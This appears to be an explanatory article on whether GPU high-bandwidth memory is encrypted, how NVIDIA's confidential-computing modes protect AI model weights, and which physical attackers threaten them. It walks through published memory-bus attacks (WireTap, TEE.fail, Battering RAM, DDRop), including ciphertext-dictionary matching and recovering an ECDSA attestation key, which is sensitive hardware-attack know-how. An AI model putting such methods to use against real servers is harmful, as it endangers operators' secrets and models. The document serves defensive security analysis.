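# Encrypting GPU high-bandwidth memory and protecting GPUs against physical attack

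## GPU memory, its encryption and the attackers considered

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of calculations in parallel, and most large AI models train and run on GPUs. The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. While the model runs, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. A processor with memory encryption encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so anyone who reads the memory by another route gets ciphertext. Server CPUs from AMD and Intel offer memory encryption. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, restricts who can address its HBM but stores the contents unencrypted.

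Interest in changing that comes from fear that model weights will be stolen. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND argued that weights are the product of nearly everything expensive in developing a model (the data, the computing, the research), and that a thief who has them needs little more than the computing power to run them. RAND also defined a scale of security levels, the highest of which assumes a top-priority operation by a leading state. Such an attacker may well be able to gain physical access to the GPU, and NVIDIA does not claim that its protections stop the more sophisticated physical attacks.

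### The path of a weight

Those protections are called confidential computing, which means running a workload in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read, with proof of what is running. The proof, called attestation, is a report signed by the chip that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the H100's implementation in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They instrumented the open-source drivers, intercepted messages between the software and the chip's internal engines, and checked their findings against NVIDIA's patents. Their account makes it possible to follow a single weight from storage to arithmetic. The weight's owner works inside a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the host cannot read.

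| Where the weight is | Form | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Ciphertext | Disk encryption protects the stored file |
| CPU caches and registers | Plaintext | The virtual machine removes the disk encryption |
| Host memory | Ciphertext | An AES engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts each write with a key unique to that virtual machine |
| Staging buffer | Ciphertext | The driver encrypts the weight with a session key it shares with the GPU and leaves it in ordinary memory that both can reach |
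| PCIe link | Ciphertext | The GPU fetches the contents of the buffer |
| Copy engine on the GPU die | Turns into plaintext | The engine checks the data and decrypts it |
| HBM | Plaintext | The weight stays here as long as the model is loaded |
| Wires between HBM and GPU die | Plaintext | The weight crosses them at each read from HBM |
| GPU caches and compute units | Plaintext | The GPU multiplies and adds |

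The CPU and GPU must hold plaintext internally to do ordinary arithmetic, but leaving data unencrypted in HBM is a design choice. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext" in the GPU's memory at run time. This is true of the H100, but the CPU keeps ciphertext in its own memory and decrypts it at the edge of the chip. Standard descriptions of confidential computing can mislead buyers on this point. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a US government draft, presents it as encryption of data while it is being processed in memory. That does not apply to the H100's memory, where a firewall on the PCIe link and rules in the memory-management hardware restrict access instead.

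A large model does not fit in one GPU. RAND put frontier models at terabytes of storage, and an H100 holds 80 GB. A one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100s, so a perfect copy of one GPU's memory would give a thief about 8 percent of the model. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, and in training they also exchange weights or weight updates. NVIDIA offers NVLink encryption on its Blackwell generation for groups of up to eight GPUs.

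### Inside the package

A GPU with HBM consists of several pieces of silicon under one cover. The GPU die contains the compute units, the caches and the memory controllers, the circuits that send reads and writes to memory. Each HBM stack has several DRAM chips on top of a base die, which connects them to the rest of the package, and vertical connections run through the silicon of the stack. The GPU die and the stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, which contains the wires between them. A model weight read from HBM therefore travels down through its stack to the base die, across the interposer, and up into a memory controller on the GPU die.

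HBM gets its speed from its large number of wires. A stack has 1,024 data wires in the generations up to HBM3 and 2,048 in HBM4, compared with 64 for an ordinary server memory module. The more important difference for an attacker is that a server memory module plugs into a socket, so an attacker can insert a board between the two to record or alter the signals. This board is called a bus interposer and is unrelated to the silicon interposer. HBM has no gap for such a board because its wires are microscopic and buried in the package. Only the power, PCIe, NVLink and management connections leave the package.

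This is the main reason the industry has left HBM in plaintext. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* calls direct probing of HBM "impractical" but warns that PCIe and other transfer paths must be treated as observable. Gu and colleagues exclude removing the package cover to probe HBM or internal wires from their threat model, because dense layers of packaging make the work difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That is a sensible engineering judgement, but it rests on an argument about difficulty rather than a measurement. A high chance of ruining the chip also deters an attacker who has a single stolen GPU with something valuable still in it much more than one who is practising on many purchased GPUs, to whom it hardly matters.

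### What encryption can and cannot guarantee

Security engineers separate three properties of protected memory. Suppose that the number 0.25 sits at some address in HBM.

Confidentiality means that an attacker who copies the memory cannot learn that the number is 0.25. Integrity means that if the attacker changes the stored bits, the GPU detects the change on the next read and does not calculate with the altered value. Freshness means that the memory rejects genuine data that is out of date. Suppose another address held the setting "debugging allowed" during start-up and now holds "debugging forbidden". An attacker who recorded the earlier contents and their checksum could write both back. A memory with freshness would reject the old setting even though its checksum is valid.

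Someone who wants to steal weights cares mostly about confidentiality. The other two properties also matter, because the GPU's programs and settings are in the same memory as the weights, and an altered instruction could make the GPU output the weights.

Memory encryption is usually built on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block using a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse this without the key. On its own, AES encrypts equal blocks to equal results, so a region full of zeros would show up as a repeating pattern. Designers remove the pattern by mixing the address into the encryption in one of two ways.

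AES-XTS computes a mask T from the address and combines it with the plaintext P before and after encryption:

C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here C is the ciphertext and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation, which flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. The same data at two addresses now gives different ciphertexts. The method needs no stored counter, and the ciphertext is the same size as the plaintext, which makes the method attractive where capacity and bandwidth are scarce. But writing the same data twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value returns. This reveals little about weights that the GPU loads once and then only reads, but it may reveal more about intermediate results that change constantly.

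Counter-mode encryption produces a keystream from the address and a counter that rises at every write, and combines it with the data:

C = P ⊕ AES(address, counter)

Repeated values no longer look alike, and the processor can prepare the keystream while it waits for the memory to answer. In exchange it has to keep track of the counters. If a counter ever repeats at the same address, the two keystreams are identical and cancel out, so that C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ and the attacker learns how the two plaintexts differ. Counter mode is also easy to tamper with: flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips exactly that bit of the plaintext. (With AES-XTS the same interference turns a whole block into noise, which is harder to exploit but still goes unreported.)

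To detect changes, the processor stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each piece of data and recomputes it at every read. A MAC is a short checksum that only the holder of a key can compute. With a 64-bit MAC, a blind forgery has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing. A MAC does not stop the debugging trick above, because the old data came with its own valid MAC. To stop it, the processor also needs a trustworthy record of which version is the latest.

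Detecting replayed messages on a link requires only a small record. Gu and colleagues found that each encrypted channel between CPU and GPU keeps a running number for each direction, and a replayed message fails because its number has already been used. Memory is harder to protect because any address may change at any time, and 80 GB contains more than a billion 64-byte blocks, each with its own history. Integrity trees address this by guaranteeing freshness for a whole memory from a single value on the chip, but they take up memory capacity and bandwidth.

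### Three physical attackers

What an attacker can take from a GPU depends first on whether it is running. A running GPU has plaintext weights in HBM and session keys on the die. Once the power is off, the session keys are gone, but data in DRAM survives briefly while its stored charge drains away. This brief survival is called remanence. The one secret that remains is the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on each chip at manufacture. Attestation relies on this key.

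If the HBM were encrypted, any data left in it after power-off would be ciphertext, and the key would be gone, provided the GPU generated a new key at each start and never stored it permanently. While the GPU was running, the plaintext would be on the GPU die and no longer in the memory stacks or on the silicon interposer. The attacker would also have a much smaller secret to extract. According to RAND, many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel such as power use or electromagnetic emission, because the channel carries too little data. With encryption, a 32-byte key would be enough to decrypt a GPU's entire memory.

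The least equipped attacker considered here is a technician with a few minutes at a rack. The GPU is running and its keys are loaded, but a few minutes is not enough time to open the GPU package. The technician can pull the GPU out of its slot, try to load altered firmware, reach the management controller, or leave a device behind. Gu and colleagues count pulling cards, flashing firmware and using management interfaces among the attacks that confidential computing is meant to withstand, mainly through signed firmware and attestation. For planted devices, RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, and a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer. Such an attacker is more likely to get administrators' passwords than the weights in HBM. Removing the GPU cuts its power, and the session keys are lost.

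A laboratory has weeks to examine a GPU with good instruments, and the threat it poses depends on how it got the GPU. A seized GPU arrives switched off, so only its fuses still hold a secret, unless the laboratory was very quick. A purchased GPU has never held anyone else's weights, but it is the more worrying case because the laboratory can put it in a server and offer the server for rent. A model owner who rents the server checks the attestation and then loads the weights voluntarily, so the GPU is running, with keys loaded, in a room the attacker controls. Confidential computing is supposed to make exactly this situation safe.

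The other reason is that an attacker who extracted the identity key from the fuses could sign attestation reports for a device that is not a GPU, and receive weights encrypted to keys the attacker chose. The software that verifies a report checks with NVIDIA whether the certificates have been revoked, but NVIDIA can revoke a certificate only if it knows the key is compromised. Encrypting HBM does not prevent this attack, because the weights never enter a genuine GPU.

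State attackers have more equipment and greater reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning for an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. A state's equipment includes the machines chip makers use to analyse failures: ion beams that cut and rewire circuits, electron microscopes, and lasers that read or disturb transistors through the back of the silicon. RAND's list of ways to defeat hardware protection includes freezing memory chips, dissolving the package, and disturbing the clock or supply voltage. RAND considers such work within the reach of skilled state actors.

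A state can also choose when to attack the GPU. It may seize a data centre by force while the machines are still running; RAND cites the soldiers who broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Or it may tamper with the chip before the customer receives it, when the GPU is switched off and holds no data, so that the alteration takes effect once the owner has loaded keys and weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor inserted during manufacture can bypass every other mechanism, and that includes an encryption engine.

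In estimating the cost of these attacks, RAND cautions that states develop a technique once and use it many times, so later attacks cost far less than the first. This effect is strong for GPUs because all units of a given GPU model have the same layout, so what a laboratory learns by destroying purchased chips applies to the targeted one.

### What Security Level 5 asks of the hardware

RAND based its five security levels on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) should plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, where the protected environment must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that environment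 and never leave it, and only audited, signed code may run. RAND noted that the GPU implementations of confidential computing available in 2024 did not meet the physical-attack condition.

RAND offered two options for SL5. The first is a completely isolated, guarded network from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave per month. The second would keep weights only inside devices modelled on hardware security modules, the sealed units in which banks and certificate authorities store and use keys without ever exporting them. These devices would perform inference and limited fine-tuning, have no means of outputting the weights, and sit in a tamperproof enclosure. RAND asked for "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This must be a mistake, because the standard has only four levels, so it is unclear how strong an enclosure RAND had in mind. RAND knew of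 no existing device of this kind and judged SL5 as a whole to be impossible at the time.

The isolated-network option matters here because guards and walls can make up for some of the tamper resistance that a chip lacks, at least where the owner of the weights controls the building. They help much less when the weights run in someone else's data centre, or when the attacker is an insider or the supplier. RAND's experts disagreed about how much security is enough. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the next step.

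In the later essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author at RAND, proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible. Nevo wants the US government to help bring anti-tamper technology into standard hardware design, and notes that the government has withheld some of that technology as too sensitive to share. Nevo also calls for public funding of AI hardware that withstands advanced physical and side-channel attacks, and for testbeds where specialists try to break it.

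Thiergart and colleagues make the most specific demands, in a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes staff of AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists. Their standard requires an accelerator to have its own root of trust, which is built-in hardware that anchors its identity and checks its firmware at start-up, and a secure key store that the host computer cannot reach. The accelerator, not the host, must decide which of its memory the host may read. It must also encrypt all traffic to other accelerators and run only signed code. To protect against physical attack, they require tamper protection in "all contexts where confidential data exists in plaintext", naming both compute cores and accelerator memory, and they list erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering.

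Under that wording, physical protection has to cover every place where data is in plaintext. With plaintext HBM, those places are the GPU die, every memory stack and the silicon interposer. If the GPU die encrypted everything it sent to memory, physical protection would only have to cover the die, although the stacks would still need some defence against altered or replayed data.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short of the standard. Memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on protections in the CPU, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they urge AI companies to approach vendors while a chip's architecture can still change, because such security features take years to develop. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

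## Vendor documents and reverse engineering: what current GPUs encrypt

NVIDIA offers confidential computing on three generations of data-centre GPU: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300, among others) and Rubin. Hopper encrypts the PCIe link, and Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs. The HBM is very probably in plaintext on both, although published accounts of Blackwell contradict each other. NVIDIA's description of Rubin doesn't specify whether its HBM is encrypted. One Blackwell card has a different kind of memory, outside the package, which NVIDIA does encrypt.

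| GPU | Traffic with the CPU | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Plaintext | HBM: access-controlled, plaintext |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | HBM: access-controlled, very probably plaintext |
| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition) | Encrypted | None: one GPU per virtual machine | GDDR7: encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Within the protected domain | Within the protected domain, 72 GPUs | HBM: "protected", with no word on encryption |

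### The attacks NVIDIA includes and excludes

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that confidential mode should withstand: software attacks, forced downgrades to older software, attacks on the cryptography, replay of old data, and "basic physical attacks". It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks".

They define neither physical category. The best clue to what they mean is their stated goal of preventing a bus interposer on PCIe or on DDR memory (the server's main memory) from leaking code or data. Such an attack is realistic, since engineers routinely use PCIe analysers to debug new chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) also cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt neural networks without loss from recorded PCIe traffic. NVIDIA protects the PCIe link with AES-GCM, a form of counter-mode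 encryption that adds a MAC to each message, and relies on the CPU maker's encryption for the DDR memory.

Gu and colleagues take "sophisticated" to cover opening the package and probing the HBM. NVIDIA does not say whether the term also covers disturbing the GPU's supply voltage from the circuit board or measuring its electromagnetic emissions. Nertney and Mandakolathur's section on side-channel attacks is about the management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that gives technicians remote access to a server. Confidential mode cuts the controller off from customer data, disables JTAG (a standard debugging port), and turns off performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. None of this reduces what leaks through power use or emissions, and a buyer worried about a state attacker should assume that NVIDIA's threat model excludes both voltage tampering and these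 leaks.

A Hopper server in confidential mode can give eight GPUs to one virtual machine, but traffic between the GPUs over NVLink stays in plaintext. That traffic crosses the circuit board to the NVSwitch chips, so an attacker could in principle tap it without opening a package. NVIDIA's stated goal names PCIe and DDR as examples of protected buses but does not mention NVLink. Blackwell, unlike Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that Hopper's switches handle plaintext, so the customer has to trust them, while Blackwell's switches are outside the trust boundary and can only forward ciphertext.

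NVIDIA's white papers describe what the hardware can do, which may be more than the software supports. The August 2025 white paper describes a confidential mode for Blackwell that covers up to eight GPUs, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and described the limit as temporary. By June 2026, Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential AI services, were running eight B300s together. PCIe IDE, which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and removes the need for a staging buffer, still lacked support elsewhere, for instance in the Linux kernel.

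According to the release notes, the software also could not replace its encryption keys during a session in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. NVIDIA warned that an attacker with physical access could silently collect ciphertext and then try to break it or the key, and advised customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Breaking AES this way remains far-fetched, but NVIDIA's warning assumes an attacker who records a link for a long time.

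### How the H100 guards its memory

Most public knowledge of how the H100 controls access to its HBM comes from reverse engineering by Gu and colleagues. In confidential mode, the GPU sets up a compute protected region, an area of its memory that holds weights, code and intermediate results. Once a compute engine has used this region, the memory-management hardware blocks it from accessing any address outside the region, and an attempt to do so causes a memory fault. A malicious or faulty program therefore cannot simply write plaintext weights to unprotected memory. Data enter and leave the region through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever they move out. Copies within the region stay in plaintext.

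The host normally controls a GPU through windows of addresses that map onto the GPU's control registers and memory, and an administrator can read or change both. In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe link blocks access to the protected region through these windows and hides most of the registers. Gu and colleagues read every four-byte position in the 16 MB register window, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the positions returned a non-zero value and 80.25 percent returned an error. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and 1,042 positions still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. Because hidden registers read as zero, an outside auditor cannot tell them from registers that do not exist.

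Small processors on the GPU die set up these barriers. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees on session keys with the driver in the confidential virtual machine. A third processor, SEC2, appears to create the protected region and produce attestation reports, and it wipes memory that programs have released. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can reach the device identity key in the fuses.

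It is unclear which processor sets up confidential mode and attestation, because NVIDIA's own accounts differ. In a conference talk, its engineers assigned both tasks to the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security, since the customer has to trust both processors. But a laboratory planning to cut into the chip would need to know which circuit handles the identity key.

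All these barriers act on requests that pass through the GPU's own logic. A probe on an HBM wire makes no request, so neither the firewall nor the protected region can block it. The sources agree that Hopper's HBM is in plaintext, and the keys that Gu and colleagues catalogued are consistent with this. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys for a session: 32 for the copy engines, six for the GPU System Processor and six for SEC2. All 44 protect communication between the CPU and GPU, not the HBM. The list of keys alone would be weak evidence, because a GPU could generate a memory key internally and never expose it to the driver.

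Even the PCIe side exposes some information. Gu and colleagues traced six paths by which data cross between the CPU and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext in shared memory, so a hostile host can watch the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. On another path, transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing reveals something about their size. The signals that report when a memory wipe has finished are also unprotected. None of these findings amounts to a theft of weights, but the path that carries the weights runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how NVIDIA protects it.

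The GPU's security also depends on the CPU's. The confidential virtual machine holds the model before the model reaches the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine does not need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect these virtual machines.

### A Blackwell card with encrypted memory

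The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition supports confidential mode but has no HBM. Its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 96 GB of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, with a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU package, so their wires run across the board, where an attacker can reach them far more easily than HBM's wires.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes state that this card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for its GPU management software, describes a setting that turns DRAM encryption on or off after a reboot. The setting applies only to Blackwell or newer GPUs that support such encryption. The manual does not name these GPUs.

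This choice fits the threat model. NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic that crosses the circuit board but, on the H100, does not encrypt traffic that stays inside the package. If that is the rule, NVIDIA decides whether to encrypt memory based on where it is located, regardless of how sensitive its contents are.

The card also weakens a common argument against encrypting HBM. Jain and colleagues write that it would impose "prohibitive overhead on every memory access", but they did not measure this overhead. NVIDIA evidently found the overhead acceptable on a GPU with about 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. HBM on a B200 is several times faster and would need correspondingly more encryption hardware, so extending encryption to it would not be trivial. NVIDIA's release notes do not identify the cipher or give the slowdown. They also do not mention MACs or freshness, and memory can be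 encrypted without either.

### The dispute over Blackwell's HBM

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, compared the speed of language models on confidential CPUs and GPUs. They write that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink, but they give no source. They tested a rented H100, not a B100, and note that no cloud provider then offered the B100 in a confidential configuration. They expected memory encryption to slow the B100 noticeably, because it had slowed their CPU tests significantly.

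Jain and colleagues disagree, writing that Hopper and Blackwell control who may read the HBM but store the weights there as plaintext. Verma and Drean also show the GPU's cores and HBM as unencrypted on both generations.

Neither source is conclusive. Jain and colleagues also write that confidential mode encrypts NVLink. They don't distinguish between Hopper and Blackwell, and according to NVIDIA the claim is wrong for Hopper. Verma and Drean have more practical experience, since their company runs models in confidential mode on both generations, but their explanation is inconsistent. They argue that everything outside the die needs encryption, but the protection they describe ends at the edge of the package and leaves out the HBM, which is outside the GPU die.

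Verma and Drean's benchmarks provide some evidence about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. To generate a token, a GPU typically has to read most of the active weights from HBM, so encryption that consumed much of the memory bandwidth should slow down text generation. With software adapted to confidential mode, they measured a slowdown of only about 1 percent in the best case. This makes HBM encryption with a large bandwidth overhead unlikely, at least if it switches on with confidential mode. The benchmarks could still have missed a well-designed engine with little overhead, or one that runs all the time and so slows the GPU equally with confidential mode on or off.

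NVIDIA's own documents suggest that the B200's HBM is unencrypted. The release notes have almost identical entries for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry mentions encrypted memory traffic. HBM encryption would be a strong selling point for the flagship product, so its omission is hard to explain if the feature exists. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present NVLink encryption as an advance of Blackwell over Hopper and mention nothing similar for HBM.

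One sentence in the white paper offers weak evidence that HBM is encrypted. It refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and Hopper's HBM is not encrypted. The white paper is also imprecise elsewhere. It says that NVIDIA encrypts data on all paths into and out of the GPU, although a few pages earlier it says that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

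The conflict most likely arises because "Blackwell" covers products with different memory. Some Blackwell GPUs do encrypt their DRAM, and Chrapek and colleagues may have mistakenly extended this to the ones with HBM, though without a citation that is a guess. The B200 and B300 very probably keep their HBM in plaintext, and a security plan should assume that they do.

The argument is not conclusive, because it rests partly on what NVIDIA left out of its documents. NVIDIA could have built an encryption engine without announcing it, or left one inactive in the silicon. Reverse engineering like that of Gu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they observed the messages between the driver and the GPU but could not see inside the GPU's closed firmware. Attestation cannot rule it out either. The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, which the customer's software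 compares with reference values from NVIDIA. A match proves that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA approved, but it does not reveal what that firmware does with the memory.

A simple check would be to query the DRAM encryption setting on a B200 and publish the result, but that result would come from NVIDIA's software. Independent proof would require reading the signals or stored data in the HBM directly, the attack that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model.

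### Hiding weights in plaintext memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for GPUs whose HBM an attacker can copy. Software for running language models normally stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a regular order, so an attacker can tell from a raw copy of memory where layers begin and what shape they have. CloakLM shuffles weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical pages of HBM, while keeping the arrangement orderly for the model's own software. It also limits how much data an attacker could extract over PCIe. It needs no new hardware, and Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models run at nearly normal speed with it.

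CloakLM aims to make attacks harder, and it excludes attackers who can read the map between the orderly arrangement and the physical pages. This exclusion matters a great deal for physical attacks because GPUs usually keep their page tables, which contain such a map, in their own memory. A complete copy of the HBM could therefore include part of the information needed to reassemble the weights, which themselves remain readable numbers. CloakLM may frustrate a thief who gets fragments, but it offers no assurance against a state with a full copy and time to reassemble it.

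### Rubin and other accelerators

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the links between them. Confidential mode on Blackwell covers at most eight GPUs. On the NVL72, a model of several terabytes could run inside one protected domain.

The claim that Rubin encrypts "every bus" covers HBM only if "bus" includes the wires inside the package, which NVIDIA's description does not specify. NVIDIA says Rubin protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but registers always hold plaintext, so "protects" must mean isolation for registers and may mean the same for memory. A buyer would need NVIDIA to state whether data leave the GPU die for the HBM as ciphertext, and whether the GPU detects altered or replayed data when it reads them back.

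In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's confidential GPUs as the only protected accelerators entering large-scale use. Gu and colleagues point to research designs for other AI processors and to two earlier academic proposals for GPUs, Graviton and HIX. Graviton required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could test it only by emulation. HIX changed the connection between CPU and GPU but did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. These sources do not show how AMD's Instinct GPUs or Google's TPUs treat their HBM, so a customer would need a specific statement from the manufacturer before assuming that either encrypts it.

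## Laboratory attacks on the memory buses of encrypted servers

Server CPUs already encrypt their memory, but four physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 defeated that encryption. WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each used a bus interposer between a memory module and its socket, with parts that cost between about $50 and $1,000. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how Intel and AMD apply AES to large server memories, and do not break AES itself. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and the CPU cannot detect whether the data it reads back are current.

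Two of the targets, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, create the confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on. Another target, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), is an older technology that protects a single program, called an enclave. In these experiments the attacker also controlled the server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand such an attacker.

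| Attack | Memory | Targets | Cost of parts | Weakness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Repeated ciphertext | Stolen SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | No freshness | Access to enclave memory, false AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Repeated ciphertext | Stolen Intel attestation key |
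| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | No freshness | Access to TDX memory, forged TDX attestation |

### Secrets in repeated ciphertext

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that addresses cross the bus in plaintext even when the data is encrypted, so an observer can follow which parts of memory a program uses. Programmers can defend against this by writing code that accesses the same addresses in the same order whatever the secret is. WireTap and TEE.fail defeat such code because they compare ciphertexts and do not need the addresses to differ.

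Suppose that a program works through a secret key two bits at a time. For each pair of bits it selects one of four known values and writes it to the same address. Under AES-XTS, each of the four values has one fixed ciphertext there. Shortened to four digits, the ciphertexts might look like this:

| Secret bits | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7C1A |
| 01 | E05D |
| 10 | 19B2 |
| 11 | A4F7 |

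An attacker who has worked out this table and then records E05D, A4F7, E05D, 19B2 knows that the secret bits are 01 11 01 10, without decrypting anything or knowing the AES key. Under counter-mode encryption, the two 01s would have been encrypted to unrelated values, and the table would have been useless.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this weakness to steal the key behind Intel's attestation. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel enclave, which signs with a scheme called ECDSA. ECDSA uses a new secret number k for every signature. If h is the hash of the signed message, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and n is a public constant, then the private key d is

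d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

Everything on the right except k is public, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the values the enclave handles while computing with k. They matched the recorded traffic against the dictionary and recovered the private key from one signing operation. The server used a fifth-generation Xeon that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

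The researchers' equipment could record only one memory channel, while a TDX server has at least eight memory modules and, with DDR5, 16 channels. One channel was enough to capture a signing key, which is only a few dozen bytes, because they controlled the operating system and could place the data they wanted on that channel. Recording only one channel would be a serious limitation for someone trying to copy a whole model from the bus.

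They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced to stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory and comparing ciphertexts. The feature does not affect a device on the memory bus, because such a device does not go through the hypervisor. The H100's firewall likewise does not affect a device on the GPU's memory bus.

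Chuang and colleagues carried out their attack for less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments and simple soldering tools. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, and the low cost surprised people who had thought such attacks required a rich laboratory. The price is low partly because it leaves out months of expert work, which a state could easily pay for.

WireTap, an earlier attack by the same group, exploited the same weakness on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* also puts its cost below $1,000, using second-hand electronics. The attack extracted an SGX attestation key. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without its protection.

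The dictionary method would not recover model weights directly, because it works only when the data can take a few values. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. The weights are at risk indirectly, since a thief who steals an attestation key can trick the owner into sending them.

### Old data that still decrypts

Battering RAM changes what the CPU reads. It builds on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses point to the same place in memory. An attacker who controlled one address could then overwrite or copy the contents of the other. BadRAM cost about $10 (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). Intel and AMD responded by adding checks for duplicate addresses when a server starts.

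The Battering RAM interposer passes those checks and only later starts redirecting addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, puts its cost at less than 50 euros. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack let its inventors read and write the memory of SGX enclaves in plaintext and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines.

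Battering RAM works only on DDR4 because DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which blocks the address trick. For almost a year, the known interposer attacks on current servers could therefore only observe bus traffic. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop's inventors call it the first attack to alter what happens on a DDR5 bus and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

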